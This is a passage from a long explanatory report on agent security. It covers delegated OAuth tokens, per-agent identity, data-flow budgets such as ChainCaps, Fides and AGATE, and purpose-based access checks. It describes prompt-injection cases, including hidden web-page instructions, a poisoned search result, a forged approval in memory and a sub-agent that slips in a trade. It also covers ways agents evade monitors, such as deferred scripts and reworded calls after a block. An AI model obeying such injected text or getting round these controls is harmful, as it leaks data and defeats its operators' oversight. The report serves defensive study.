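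There were clues besides the credential. Help Net Security reports that ARTEX does not hide its behaviour by default, and that its bursts of varied requests and rapid retries stand out in logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that this may change once somebody builds such a framework for stealth.

### Limits that the screens used to impose

Most people use business software through screens that offer certain actions in a certain order. *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), from Okta-owned Auth0, argues that access control developed around people, whose sessions and interfaces limit what they can do, and background services, which follow fixed workflows. An agent has neither of these limits.

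A support worker might issue refunds through a form that shows one order at a time, accepts refunds up to $50 and sends anything larger to a manager. The billing API behind the form may accept any refund from a caller with the scope "billing:write". In Auth0's example, an AI support agent holds that scope because no narrower billing scope exists. When a user asks for a full refund on a $10,000 order, the agent issues it.

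The form was never a secure barrier, since a worker with the right technical knowledge could have sent the same request to the API. Few people did, and the form shaped what everyone else did. An agent always skips the form, so the company has to enforce the $50 cap and the manager's approval somewhere that the agent's calls must pass through. Rules that interface designers once wrote into a form become entries in tokens and authorization policies, which identity teams usually manage. This is the most persuasive reason to say that API security has become identity security, because it would hold even if no agent were ever hijacked.

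Auth0 advises against creating a scope for every such rule, because there would be too many scopes. It puts the rule in a policy engine instead. The company stores a limit of $50 for the support agent, and the software around the model sends the engine the proposed amount. If the agent proposes a $75 refund, the engine refuses because the amount exceeds the limit. The software can then ask a person to approve the refund. If the engine allows the refund, the software obtains a short-lived token for that kind of action and that customer, makes the call and discards the token. The model never holds a credential, so a hidden instruction can't make it reveal one.

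Policies can also enforce some of the order that the form imposed. One of Auth0's example rules lets an agent refund an order only if it has an active ticket with that customer, which has much the same effect as making a worker open the ticket first. Other limits are easier to forget. The cap applies to each refund, so an agent could give away the same $10,000 in 200 refunds of $50. A worker filling in forms would have run out of patience or been noticed by a manager, so nobody had to write down a limit on the total.

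### One identity per agent, with an owner

Policies like these only work if the software that enforces them can tell one agent from another. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity instead of a shared secret or another program's service account. The company records what the agent may do and why, and names an owner responsible for approvals and incident response. If five agents share one key, nobody can tell from the log which of them made a call, and revoking the key to stop one agent stops all five.

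Administrators then manage the identity much as they would an employee's account. They check the agent before it starts work, renew its credentials, suspend it if something goes wrong and remove it when its job ends. Kolhe adds that when an employee leaves, their agents should lose access at the same time, which would also deal with forgotten agents whose credentials still work. Microsoft stresses that an emergency shutdown must invalidate both an agent's credentials and the tokens it already holds. Otherwise the agent may keep working until its last token expires.

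Microsoft would keep an agent's identity stable and make its permissions temporary. It describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because this is quick and the work seems to involve only reading. The team later grants a wider role, instead of redesigning the first one, so that the agent can fix the problems it finds. With temporary grants, the agent would keep a narrow read-only role and get write access to one resource only while it makes one repair. The grant has to expire automatically, since a temporary permission that someone must remember to remove tends to become permanent.

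Microsoft also wants each tool to check the agent's role and scope again on every call. If the mail service relies on the agent's host to check, an attacker who controls the host controls the mail service too.

### A token through two hops

If one agent hands work to another by passing on its token, the second agent can do everything the first could. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), often called RFC 8693, sets out an alternative in which a program presents a token to the authorization server and receives a new one for its next call. The request can contain a subject token, which represents the person the work is for, and an actor token, which represents the program that will do it.

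In the new token, the "sub" (subject) field identifies the person, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the program making the call. When the job moves on to another program, the authorization server can nest the earlier "act" value inside the new one.

Suppose the personnel director asks an office agent for the salary summary. The office agent asks an analysis agent to read the spreadsheet and save a draft. The analysis agent then has to call the company's file service.

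| | Token after the director approves the task | Token for the call to the analysis agent | Token for the call to the file service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program using it | Office agent | Office agent | Analysis agent |
| sub | Director | Director | Director |
| act | None | Office agent | Analysis agent, with the office agent nested inside |
| Service that accepts it | File and mail services | Analysis agent | File service |
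| Scope | files.read, files.write, mail.send | files.read, files.write | files.read |

The last token, without its signature and dates, would look something like this:

```
{
  "sub": "director@example.com",
  "aud": "https://files.example.com",
  "scope": "files.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://analysis.example.com",
    "act": { "sub": "https://office.example.com" }
  }
}
```

The "aud" (audience) field restricts the token to the file service. The file service can check that the director may open the spreadsheet, that the analysis agent may act for her and that the token covers reading. If a hostile instruction takes over the analysis agent, the agent can't send mail with this token. To save the draft, the analysis agent exchanges the token it received from the office agent again, this time for one that allows writing. Each token can expire quickly; in an example Jones gives, the new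 token works for one minute.

### When an agent issues itself a fresh token

Developers can avoid this by letting the analysis agent obtain a token in its own name. DataRobot's *Delegation chains, the confused deputy, and the protocols you actually deploy* calls this flattening the chain. The token's "sub" field then identifies the analysis agent, and the "act" field is missing. The token's scope is whatever the agent's own account allows, perhaps every file in the personnel department.

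Then the file service can no longer check whether the director may open the spreadsheet, because nothing in the token identifies her. The intern can again get the salaries through the agent, and the log does not show whose request led to the call.

Token exchange can lose information in the other direction too. If the program sends only the director's token and none of its own, the file service cannot distinguish the agent from the director, which Jones calls impersonation. Her permissions still apply, but the log looks as if she opened the file herself. An administrator who wants to block the agent at the file service would have to block her as well.

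The preserved chain, which DataRobot presents as the way to avoid the confused deputy problem, works in the intern's case because the intern's own lack of permission now counts, but it doesn't protect against a hidden instruction on a web page that the director's agent reads. The agent then acts with permissions the director did delegate, and both fields of the token are correct.

A fresh token is sometimes the right choice. Nobody is waiting for the result of the nightly headcount job, so a token in the job's own name is accurate.

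### What token exchange leaves to the company

Jones requires a service to decide whether to allow a call using only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. The earlier actors nested in the token are "informational only". The file service may refuse a call because it comes from the analysis agent, but not because the office agent appears one level down. If a contractor's agent that the company distrusts works through a trusted agent, the file service must ignore the contractor's agent even though the token lists it.

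The company can apply such a rule earlier, when the analysis agent asks for its token. The office agent is still the current actor in the token that agent presents, so the authorization server can refuse the exchange. This check only covers one step back. The subject's token can also list who may act for that person, and the server can check that list before it issues a new token.

Nested actors are therefore mainly useful to investigators, and even for them the record has weaknesses. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no interoperable rules for preserving, extending or validating the path from one exchange to the next. The paper's proposal is a draft by individual engineers, not an adopted standard. Until something like it exists, a company depends on its own authorization server to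 keep the list complete, and it is harder to get that assurance for other companies' servers.

The standard does not require the scope to shrink either. Jones writes that the new token "might be" more narrowly scoped, and suggests the scope field as a way to limit abuse of delegated rights. The scopes in the table above shrink because a careful company chose that policy. An authorization server could follow the standard and still give the analysis agent permission to send mail. One of the five properties Kolhe expects from an identity system is that scope decreases at each delegation and never increases. He also lists RFC 8693 among the standards his approach builds on. A buyer should ask how a product enforces the decrease, because support for RFC 8693 does not guarantee it.

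Asking for several scopes at several services in one request can also widen a grant by accident, because Jones interprets this as a request for every scope at every service. An agent that needs to read from the payroll store and write to the drafts folder should therefore ask for two tokens. If it combined the requests, it would also be asking to write to payroll.

Cancelling the director's original token does not necessarily cancel the tokens that agents obtained by exchanging it, because implementations don't have to pass on a cancellation. This is the practical reason for lifetimes of a minute or so, since any tokens the company fails to cancel will soon expire.

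### Requests for one action on one resource

The scope "files.read" in the final token still covers every file that the director can open. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, defines a more precise request for cases where a list of scopes is too coarse. Its examples include a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant, and read access to one directory together with write access to one file. The program sends a structured description with a type, such as "payment_initiation", and the details that type calls for, which for a payment would be the amount, the currency, the recipient's name and the account number. The authorization server shows the user these details and, once the user agrees, attaches them to the token. The payment service then checks the actual payment against them.

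For the $10,000 refund, such a request would contain the order, the customer and the amount, so the resulting token would not work for any other refund. Auth0 combines these requests with a message to a person's phone, so the person approves a specific refund instead of general access to billing.

Developers have to write the requests carefully because every value in one field combines with every value in the others. Lodderstedt and colleagues give the example of a request with the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos", which asks for all four combinations. A program that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two separate descriptions.

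The people who run the APIs also have to define the types and fields, and there is no standard way to compare two requests and decide which would give more access. Write access may include read access in one API but not in another. Lodderstedt and colleagues leave the comparison to whoever defines each type. A company that wants grants to shrink at every hop therefore has to write its own test for each type to check that a new grant is smaller than the previous one.

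Agents also have trouble finding out what to ask for. An authorization server can publish the names of the types it supports. But Zehavi (2026), an engineer at Raiffeisen Bank International, notes in the draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* that the standard has no format for describing those types, so developers settle the details privately. That works between a bank and a known partner, but it doesn't suit an agent that encounters a new tool halfway through a task.

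MCP, the common standard for connecting agents to tools, has gone further with ordinary scopes. According to DataRobot, the mid-2025 version of its specification adopted OAuth 2.1 and a standard format for protected services to publish their requirements. An agent can learn from this where to get a token and which scope a tool needs, then request only that scope. Narrowing a token does little good if a server accepts requests without one, and DataRobot says a large share of the MCP servers in use have weak authorization or none, though it gives no figure.

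### The salary summary still goes out

Suppose every agent at a company has its own identity and owner, the tokens show who asked and who is acting, and the grant covers one file and one distribution list. The results differ between versions of the salary task.

| What happens | Result with a grant for one file and one list |
| --- | --- |
| A hidden instruction on the benchmarks page adds an outside address | Refused, because the grant does not include that address |
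| The model opens the raw spreadsheet instead of the approved pay statistics | Refused, if the grant covers only the statistics |
| The model picks a list that includes outside consultants | Refused, unless the person approved that list by mistake |
| The agent reads the spreadsheet, summarises it and emails the approved list, as asked | Allowed |

Narrow grants work well in three of the four cases, including two that involved no attack. They don't help in the last case, because the token has no field for limiting what the message may reveal about the file.

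Microsoft accepts part of this objection and advises companies to analyse an agent's permissions together and to use separate roles or tools for reading and writing. Separating them limits what an attacker gains by taking over one, but it would not have stopped the email. The analysis agent would still have read the spreadsheet with read-only permission and passed its summary to the office agent, which would have sent it with send-only permission.

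Narrowing a grant limits the authority an agent passes down the chain, but not the text that comes back. Kolhe cites a demonstration by the security research group Unit 42 in which a sub-agent hid a stock trade inside a routine reply, and he blames the failure to narrow scope at each step. But if the main agent made the trade with its own permissions, a narrower token for the sub-agent would not have prevented it.

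One identity rule could have prevented the salary email. Kolhe argues that an agent serving several people should work with only the permissions they all share. Suppose the director can read the salary file, the headcount report and the staff handbook, but a consultant on the list can read only the handbook. An agent writing to both could then use only the handbook, and the file service would refuse to give it the salary file.

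This does answer the objection, but it requires the agent to declare its audience before it reads anything. The rule would also stop the director from sending the list a harmless total from the headcount report, even though she may be entitled to share it. An outside address may have no permissions on record, and then the agent could use nothing. Companies would need exceptions, and each exception would again depend on what the message contains.

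How far Kolhe is right that there is "no other kind" of agent security depends largely on what "authorization" includes. If it means deciding whether a given caller may perform a given operation, the salary email is a counterexample. If it includes judging a whole sequence of calls and the information that flows through it, the salary email is an authorization failure, and Pandey and colleagues classify such chains that way. But the standards Kolhe lists don't include that check. His list of failures with "one root cause" is also too broad, because it includes state-backed attackers who used Claude Code against their targets, and in that case the agent belonged to the attackers.

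Supporters of the identity view reply, more modestly, that the other controls need identity to work. Kolhe argues that companies now buy separate tools for storing tokens, filtering API traffic and reporting on governance, and that none of them has the whole history of a request. The need is clearest in audit. Microsoft wants every log entry to include the agent, its role and effective scope, the resource, the action, the user it worked for and an identifier shared by all entries for the same task. An investigator could then match an entry at the file service (the analysis agent read the salary file for the director at 10:02) with one at the mail service (the office agent wrote to the list for the director at 10:04). With a shared service account and no common identifier, the two entries would look unrelated among thousands of others.

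The log helps explain the leak only after the email has gone out. On preventing leaks, the reply is convincing when a rule spans several services. A rule that only personnel staff may receive text based on the salary file depends on reliable records of who the personnel staff are and which agents act for them. The reply is less convincing within a single host. To block all email after an agent opens the payroll folder, a host needs only its own record of that run, so it could enforce the rule on an agent with no identity.

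## The case for limits that travel with the data

Narrow grants let the salary summary through because the mail service can't detect that the text came from the spreadsheet. Some researchers conclude that companies should control the values moving through a chain, such as a file's contents, a web page or a summary, as well as the programs that move them. The software around the agent would record where each value came from or where it may go, and check that record before letting the value out.

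The 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* presents limits that travel with the data as an extension of information-flow control, which Denning described for ordinary computer systems in 1976. Information-flow control sorts data into security classes and restricts which classes may flow into which others.

### One rule for the spreadsheet

A rule attached to data covers chains of actions that nobody foresaw. A company can attach a limit to a spreadsheet once, and the limit still applies if an agent summarises the contents, translates them or saves them elsewhere.

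A limit that travels with the data also applies regardless of why the agent took the step. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out that models misread requests and make unnecessary calls even when all their data is trustworthy, with consequences similar to those of an attack. A check on the data's origin catches both attacks and mistakes, and ordinary code can perform it without relying on a model.

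Vetting tools in advance is a poor substitute for limits that travel with the data. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on skill whose code always sends an email with whatever body the model supplies. One version has written instructions to use a fixed template, while another has instructions to copy a password out of the context. The code is identical, so a reviewer who examines only the code can't tell the safe version from the leaking one. Immediately before the call, the software can check the actual text, the files already read and the user's request, and can still stop the email.

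### A budget for every value

Jiang and colleagues built ChainCaps for cases like the salary email. It is a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers that intercepts every call and every result, so developers don't have to change the model or the servers.

The proxy gives each value a budget, the set of sinks it may still reach. Each entry combines an operation with a scope, such as writing files under one folder or sending requests to one web address. Permission for a scope includes every narrower scope inside it, so a value that may be written to a folder may also be written to its subfolders.

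Companies set the limits in manifests, which describe their tools and data sources. Init(o) is the largest budget that data from source o can ever have. Pass(t) is an upper limit on the budget of anything that tool t returns. When the agent proposes a call to t with arguments a, the proxy works out Req(t, a), the particular sink that the call needs. It then applies three rules:

```
Reading from source o:   B(v) = Init(o)
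Producing y with tool t: B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x1) ∩ … ∩ B(xk)
Calling a sink:          Req(t, a) must be in B(x) for every
                         value x that contributed to a
```

The symbol ∩ means intersection, which keeps only the entries that appear in every set. The values x1 to xk are the inputs that the tool used to make y.

For the salary task, suppose the company allows salary data on the director's screen and in the personnel folder, but nowhere else. The benchmarks page is public, so it may also go out by email. With only these three sinks, the budgets are:

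```
B(spreadsheet)  = {display, personnel folder}
B(benchmarks)   = {display, personnel folder, email list}
Pass(summarize) = {display, personnel folder, email list}

B(summary) = Pass(summarize) ∩ B(spreadsheet) ∩ B(benchmarks)
           = {display, personnel folder}
```

The call to send_email requires "email list", which is not in the summary's budget, so the proxy blocks it. The agent can still show the summary to the director or save it in the personnel folder. The budget depends on what the text came from, not its wording, so a sentence about the company paying its engineers well below the market has the same budget as a copied column of figures.

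Pass(summarize) makes no difference here, but a tool's Pass set matters when its output is more sensitive than its input. For example, a tool that turns a staff number into a home address may receive a harmless number. Its Pass set can exclude every outside destination so that the address can't be sent outside.

### Why extra steps cannot restore a permission

Jiang and colleagues state the guarantee as a non-amplification theorem, meaning that a chain can't create authority its sources lacked. If the proxy allows a sink call (t, a) without a special exception, then Req(t, a) is in Init(o) for every source o that contributed to a, directly or through other values.

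The proof follows the data from its sources to the sink. A value fresh from a source has the budget Init(o). A derived value's budget is an intersection that includes each input's budget, so it is a subset of each one. Applying this at every step shows that the final value's budget is a subset of the initial budget of every source behind it. The sink rule requires the call's destination to be in that final budget, so the destination must be in all the initial ones.

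"Email list" is not in Init(spreadsheet), so the proxy will not let the agent email any text based on the spreadsheet, however many times the agent summarises, translates or reformats it. Because this holds for chains of any length, it solves the problem of counting chains. The theorem assumes that the manifests are correct and that the proxy can observe every movement of data it needs to control.

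### Text that the model writes itself

An agent's model often writes the arguments for its next call, and the proxy can't determine which parts of the context influenced them. When the salary agent composes an email, the text may draw on the spreadsheet, the benchmarks page, both or neither.

ChainCaps assumes that anything the model writes may draw on everything in its context. It therefore limits the model's output to a context budget, which is the intersection of the budgets of everything that has entered the context. Once the agent has read the salary file, it can't email anything to the list in the same session, even a canteen menu. ChainCaps can reduce these false alarms by resetting the context budget between tasks, but this is safe only if the host also clears the model's context.

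Jiang and colleagues replayed 163 recorded runs with parts of ChainCaps switched off. The share of attacks ChainCaps blocked fell by 7 percentage points without the context budget and by 17 points without the intersection rule.

### Exceptions for one call

Sometimes the director has a good reason to send the summary. For these cases, ChainCaps accepts a signed token that permits one call it would otherwise block. Each token is valid only for a specific sink request and data with a specific history, and the proxy rejects forged or reused tokens. In a test where attackers adapted to the defence, ChainCaps blocked all 14 attacks, including attempts to abuse these tokens.

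Budgets that only shrink would leave many tasks stuck unless there were a way to unblock them. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an agent's accumulated data is too sensitive or too untrustworthy for a call, reading more data can never remove the obstacle. Someone with the authority can approve that exact call, or the company can provide a trusted cleaning step, such as a program that strips out personal details, so that the agent sends the cleaned version.

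APPA can also keep the data away from the main agent. Suppose an agent has to send a stranger's email to the right team. A temporary copy of the agent reads the email and may return only one answer from a fixed list, such as "refund", "complaint" or "other". The email never enters the main context, so the main agent keeps its permissions. A hidden instruction in the email could still make the copy return the wrong answer, and Kravchenko and colleagues leave it to the company to decide whether to trust the answer.

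An approval under APPA leaves the limits on the data unchanged, so a second email with the same summary needs a second approval. The person who approves the call must still judge whether the summary reveals too much, since the budget does not cover that.

### The live test

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones, such as preparing reports from several documents and sending approved messages. Five models attempted each task three times with ChainCaps and three times without it, using real tools.

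| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | Attacks that succeeded with it | Ordinary tasks completed with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

The five models differed widely in how often they carried out an attack without ChainCaps, but with it the rates were all below 5%. Newer models have since replaced most of the five, and their unprotected rates would probably be different. The protected rates depend less on the model's judgement, which is the main reason to enforce the limit in code.

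The test measures how reliably the proxy enforces its budgets, not whether those budgets are right. An attack counted as successful if restricted data reached a sink outside its source's budget, or helped to authorize one. If the company had mistakenly allowed salary data to go out by email, the salary leak would not have counted. The budgets in this test came from carefully written manifests, and ChainCaps performs much worse with careless ones. Jiang and colleagues chose tasks that concentrate on harmful combinations, so the rates without protection are not estimates of how often office agents leak data.

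ChainCaps stopped every attack in seven of the 12 categories, including those that mixed restricted and public sources. Most failures were in three others: running code indirectly, following hidden instructions and leaking data through the command line. In those cases the agent could write a script to run later, or pass data between commands where the proxy couldn't monitor it.

### Combining the tools' policies before the agent starts

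*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, from Microsoft AI, describes a check that begins before the agent reads anything. Its Dynamic Security Control Compositor combines the policies of the tools an agent requests for a session into one. Each tool's policy gives the highest classification of data the tool handles (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted), the network zones where it may run and whether its data must stay inside the company. It also sets standard security controls to Allow, Restrict or Deny.

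The Compositor then works through four steps:

1. It looks for contradictions. If one tool's policy keeps data inside the company and another's explicitly allows work on the public internet, it rejects the session.
2. For each security control, it takes the strictest setting that any tool declares and records which tool imposed it. One Deny outweighs any number of Allows.
3. It combines the rules on data. The session gets the highest classification of any of its tools, and one tool's ban on sending data outside applies to all of them. The Compositor rejects the session if Confidential data could meet a tool that sends outside, or if the tools have no network zone in common.
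4. It compares the controls from step 2 with the data flows from step 3. Two tools may restrict transfers across the company's boundary without forbidding them, while a third sets the same control to Deny. An outside transfer that the first two would have allowed then causes a rejection.

Each combination takes a maximum, a minimum or an intersection, so adding a tool can only tighten the session's policy. A team adding a tool to an approved set can compare the new tool with the combined policy instead of reviewing the whole set again.

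Comparing the new tool with each existing tool in turn would not be enough. Suppose three tools may run in these network zones:

| Tool | Permitted zones |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A and B |
| 2 | B and C |
| 3 | A and C |

Tools 1 and 2 can both run in zone B, tools 2 and 3 in zone C, and tools 1 and 3 in zone A. A reviewer who checked only pairs would approve all three combinations, but no zone allows all three tools. An agent using them together would have to move data between zones, which the zone limits are meant to prevent.

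Most of the Compositor's other rules don't have this problem. For example, the highest classification in a session always comes from one tool, so the reviewer can find any clash by comparing that tool with the one that can't handle such data. The paper treats zones as the only exception, but step 4 seems to allow another. By default, the Compositor rejects sessions whose tools have different classifications, but an optional mode accepts them. In that mode, one tool could send data outside, a second could handle Internal data and a third could set a boundary control to Deny. Step 4 rejects a session only when all three conditions hold, and no pair of these tools meets all three.

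Under the paper's own policies, the Compositor would reject the salary task before the agent opened the spreadsheet, because the file reader handles Confidential data and the email tool sends data outside. It would also reject emailing the canteen menu, because the policy is set for the file reader, not for each file. ChainCaps can give the two files different budgets.

The Compositor's second phase does take particular data into account, labeling each resource when the agent opens it and raising the session's classification to match. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent queries employee salaries and then tries to upload a file to the cloud, and the Compositor ends the session. The rules of step 3 should have prevented a session with both tools from starting, so the scenario shows the second phase as a backup. The evidence for the Compositor consists of such scenarios and a count of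 the tool combinations it blocks, and it includes no live attacks like those in the ChainCaps test.

### Fides and CaMeL

Two earlier systems introduced much of this approach to agents. Fides, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, labels each value with who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. When a tool returns untrusted data, Fides can store it in a variable and show the model only the variable's name, so a hidden instruction never reaches the model that chooses the next call. A separate model without tools can read the variable and answer questions about it. CaMeL also uses two models, according to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026). One turns the user's request into a program without seeing any tool results, and the other reads the untrusted content but can't change the program. CaMeL attaches to each value a record of its origin and permitted recipients, and tool-specific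 policies check that record before a call.

Fides also protects against untrusted data influencing an agent's actions, which a budget of destinations does not cover. For example, a stranger's message might supply a false account number for a payment. The number isn't secret, so its budget may allow it to go anywhere. The system needs to check whether the number came from someone with a right to choose it. Fides can require a message's recipient to come from trusted data while letting the body draw on a web page. In tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, Costa and colleagues found that no genuine attack succeeded once Fides enforced its policies.

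Jiang and colleagues argue that budgets express policies more easily than a single label on each value. With ten possible destinations, a company would need 1,024 labels to distinguish every combination, whereas a budget needs ten yes-or-no entries. When they replayed recorded attacks by GPT-5.1, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% and a model of Fides blocked 16.1%. But their model of Fides used simple labels, and Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list a value's authorized readers and shrink by intersection. For a rule about who may receive an email, such a list restricts recipients much as a budget does, so the replay is better evidence against simple labels than against Fides.

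### AGATE and matching text to its source

A budget that covers the whole context blocks harmless information, such as the canteen menu, along with sensitive information, such as salaries. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is more permissive and checks outgoing text for signs that it actually contains material from a protected source.

AGATE runs in the host. When the agent reads a file or web page, AGATE stores the source along with fingerprints of overlapping 12-character stretches of its text. Before a call that crosses a protected boundary, it compares the outgoing fields with those fingerprints. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a maintenance guide that tells an agent to read a "deployment check" value from a local file and put it in a public internet address record. The value is a password, and anyone who controls that domain can read it. The name doesn't show that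 it is a password, but AGATE can match the value to the file it came from.

AGATE separately checks who authorized the action. Only the company's own settings or an approval that arrives through the host can create a permission, so text in the agent's context can't. In one test, a memory file falsely claimed that the user had approved all future refunds, and AGATE refused the refund call because the company had not permitted that tool. Permissions can expire, cover a fixed number of uses and limit the total amount spent. A total limit would stop an agent from splitting one large refund into many small ones under one permission, though Zhang and colleagues note that AGATE doesn't add up spending across separate permissions.

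Text matching would let the agent send the canteen menu after reading the salary file. It could also let through the sentence about engineers' pay, because that sentence need not share 12 characters in a row with the spreadsheet. This is a serious weakness when the agent's task is to summarise. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, AGATE refused a request to delete emails permanently because it contained text from an untrusted source. The agent rewrote the parameters, and a later request got through. PACE compares outgoing text with secrets in several encodings, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison misses paraphrases and translations.

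Tracking everything the model has read catches paraphrases that text matching misses, but it also blocks more unrelated work. Text matching can cause false alarms too. In six of 11 ordinary file-processing scenarios, AGATE refused at least one call. Tracking is the better fit for salary data, where a single sentence can reveal the secret.

### Where these systems lose sight of the data

A proxy can control only the calls that pass through it. If the agent is allowed to run shell commands, it can write the salary figures into a script that sends them later, and a proxy in front of the MCP servers may detect only the file write. Zhang and colleagues recorded an effect that occurred about 25 seconds after a tool had apparently finished, with no matching event in their log. On OpenCode, one of the hosts they tested, AGATE could record a suspicious call but could not stop it.

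Some tools read data and send it elsewhere in a single call. Kravchenko and colleagues tested one that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside address. A monitor that looks only at data the agent already holds will approve the call and detect the ledger afterwards. As stated, ChainCaps' sink rule has the same gap, because the ledger isn't among the call's arguments. Before deciding, APPA adds the limits on the data the tool is expected to bring in, so it can block the call before the tool reads anything.

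Limits can also be lost when an agent stores data. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves a confidential sales forecast to its memory and uses it in a report three days later. Unless the limits are stored with the text, the second session treats the forecast as new data. Under ChainCaps' first rule, a file the agent reads back gets the budget of the place where it was stored. A company should therefore let agents save data only in folders whose budgets are at least as tight as the data's own. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, stores the labels with the data and restores them when a later task uses it.

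Information can also pass through the model's choices without any text moving. Suppose an agent learns only whether average pay is below the market, and then sends the staff one of two prepared messages. Neither message contains text from the spreadsheet, but a recipient who knows how the agent chooses can work out whether pay is below the market. Costa and colleagues say that Fides restricts direct flows of data, not indirect ones like this. They consider full protection too restrictive because it would effectively forbid nearly all public actions after any secret read. ChainCaps' context budget would catch this example if the answer had entered the context, because both messages would inherit the spreadsheet's limits. However, ChainCaps would have no call to check if the agent signalled the answer by sending no message.

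SPA tracks choices as well as text. Its model must write the whole plan before any tool runs, in a restricted language that makes every branch explicit, so SPA can check what each branch depends on. With both kinds of check on, the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed when no attack was present fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the loss to plans that pass outside data into important actions, which many legitimate tasks require.

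Cai and colleagues look for this kind of influence after the fact. In one of their cases, a poisoned search result contains an instruction to submit the agent's findings to an outside address before doing anything else. The agent obeys, but the text it sends contains nothing from the poisoned result. The researchers' tool replaces the result with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still have made the call. This can help an investigator but comes too late to prevent the leak. On their own benchmark, the tool found far more of these flows than a baseline modelled on Fides. The comparison probably understates what Fides can do, because Costa and colleagues' own policy would block the call if the search result had entered the context openly and the company treated the call as consequential.

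The guarantees also depend on accurate manifests. Jiang and colleagues provide a checker that finds careless mistakes, such as a scope that covers every address, but it can't detect a deliberately false manifest. If the summarising tool sends each text it receives to its developer, and its manifest declares no outside sink, the proxy has no basis for blocking the call. The salaries then leave the company before the proxy computes a budget for the summary.

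## The case for checking purpose, and what watching single runs cannot show

A data budget blocks the salary email regardless of who asks or why, so the director needs an exception each time she has a good reason to send it. Some security companies and researchers want to make access depend on what the agent is trying to accomplish, so that it holds a permission only while using it for its assigned job. Vendors usually call this intent-based security. *Local Allow, Global Deny*, the paper by Pandey and colleagues that defined compositional failure, accepts that purpose matters but proves that no reliable check on a single run can detect one kind of purpose violation.

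### The same call for different jobs

Token Security's *Why AI Agent Security Must be Intent-Based* (2026) argues that ordinary access control covers what an identity may do, but not the objective an agent is working towards. One agent may be resolving an outage while another investigates unusual cloud costs. Both read logs, call the same APIs and change settings, so their records in the identity system look nearly identical. A company that has written down each agent's objective can grant only the permissions that objective needs and treat anything else as a warning sign.

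In *The role of intent in securing AI agents*, Apelblat adds a practical argument for checking an agent's purpose. He is the chief executive of Token Security, which sells software for doing this. He argues that reviewing thousands of low-level permissions is neither scalable nor meaningful. A reviewer could instead read a profile of each agent that lists its approved objectives, its limits and the conditions for access. People who know the business but not its cloud provider's API could take part in the review.

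His example of why purpose matters is weaker. Two agents use the same cloud APIs, one to observe and the other to make changes, and he argues that without a check on intent, both can end up with the same broad access. Separate read and write scopes would already distinguish them. Purpose matters more when the operation is the same. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby et al., 2026) gives the example of analysing a malicious prompt, which is normal work for a security agent but outside a travel planner's job.

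Purpose also gives a monitor a standard for judging a sequence of calls. Banerjee (2026), in *When "Who Are You?" Is No Longer Enough*, describes a large retailer whose agent had legitimate permission to read transaction records and write to a staging ledger. The agent combined the two in a way nobody had anticipated, and the company's reconciliation process went wrong badly enough to draw regulatory scrutiny. Banerjee, an identity consultant, does not name the retailer or explain what the agent wrote, so nobody else can check the story. If accurate, it is a rare public example of two legitimate permissions causing harm together.

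Banerjee would put three questions to every request for access:

- What task has the agent declared, and can the company verify that declaration?
- Do the agent's actions so far fit the pattern expected for that task?
- Is the requested permission any wider than the task needs?

A narrow grant already deals with the last question. The question about the agent's actions so far is the main addition.

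### Turning a purpose into rules

The main difficulty is that a purpose such as "help the sales team" is "too broad to secure", as Apelblat himself says in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*. A company has to translate it into limits on which systems the agent may touch, what kinds of action it may take, what may trigger them, how far it may act alone and when it must ask a person. If a request falls outside those limits, the software should block it, send it to a person for approval or reduce the agent's tools.

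The result of this translation looks much like the policies Auth0 would put in a policy engine. Purpose helps people decide what the rules should be, but the software enforces the rules. Token Security (2026) says its platform works from "declared and observed" intent. Observed intent is a poor standard by itself, because an agent that has exceeded its job from the start would appear to be doing its normal work.

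Researchers have tried to automate the translation of a user's intent into limits on an agent's actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of agent defences, finds that all of them serve to judge whether an action matches the user's intent, which either a model infers or people state. The Conseca system in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) combines the two approaches. A language model reads the user's request and context the developer has chosen to trust, then writes limits for each tool, with a plain-language reason for each limit. The user can approve the limits before the agent starts. If the developer trusts the company's address list, for example, the model can restrict email to one team rather than the whole company. Trusting more context makes the limits more precise but gives an attacker more places to influence them.

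IntentCap, the system in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026), relies less on the model's judgement. A model drafts short-lived permissions from the user's request, the workflow's instructions, the tool descriptions and the runtime environment, and ordinary code checks the draft before any action takes effect. Each source controls only certain fields, and combining sources can narrow a permission but never widen it.

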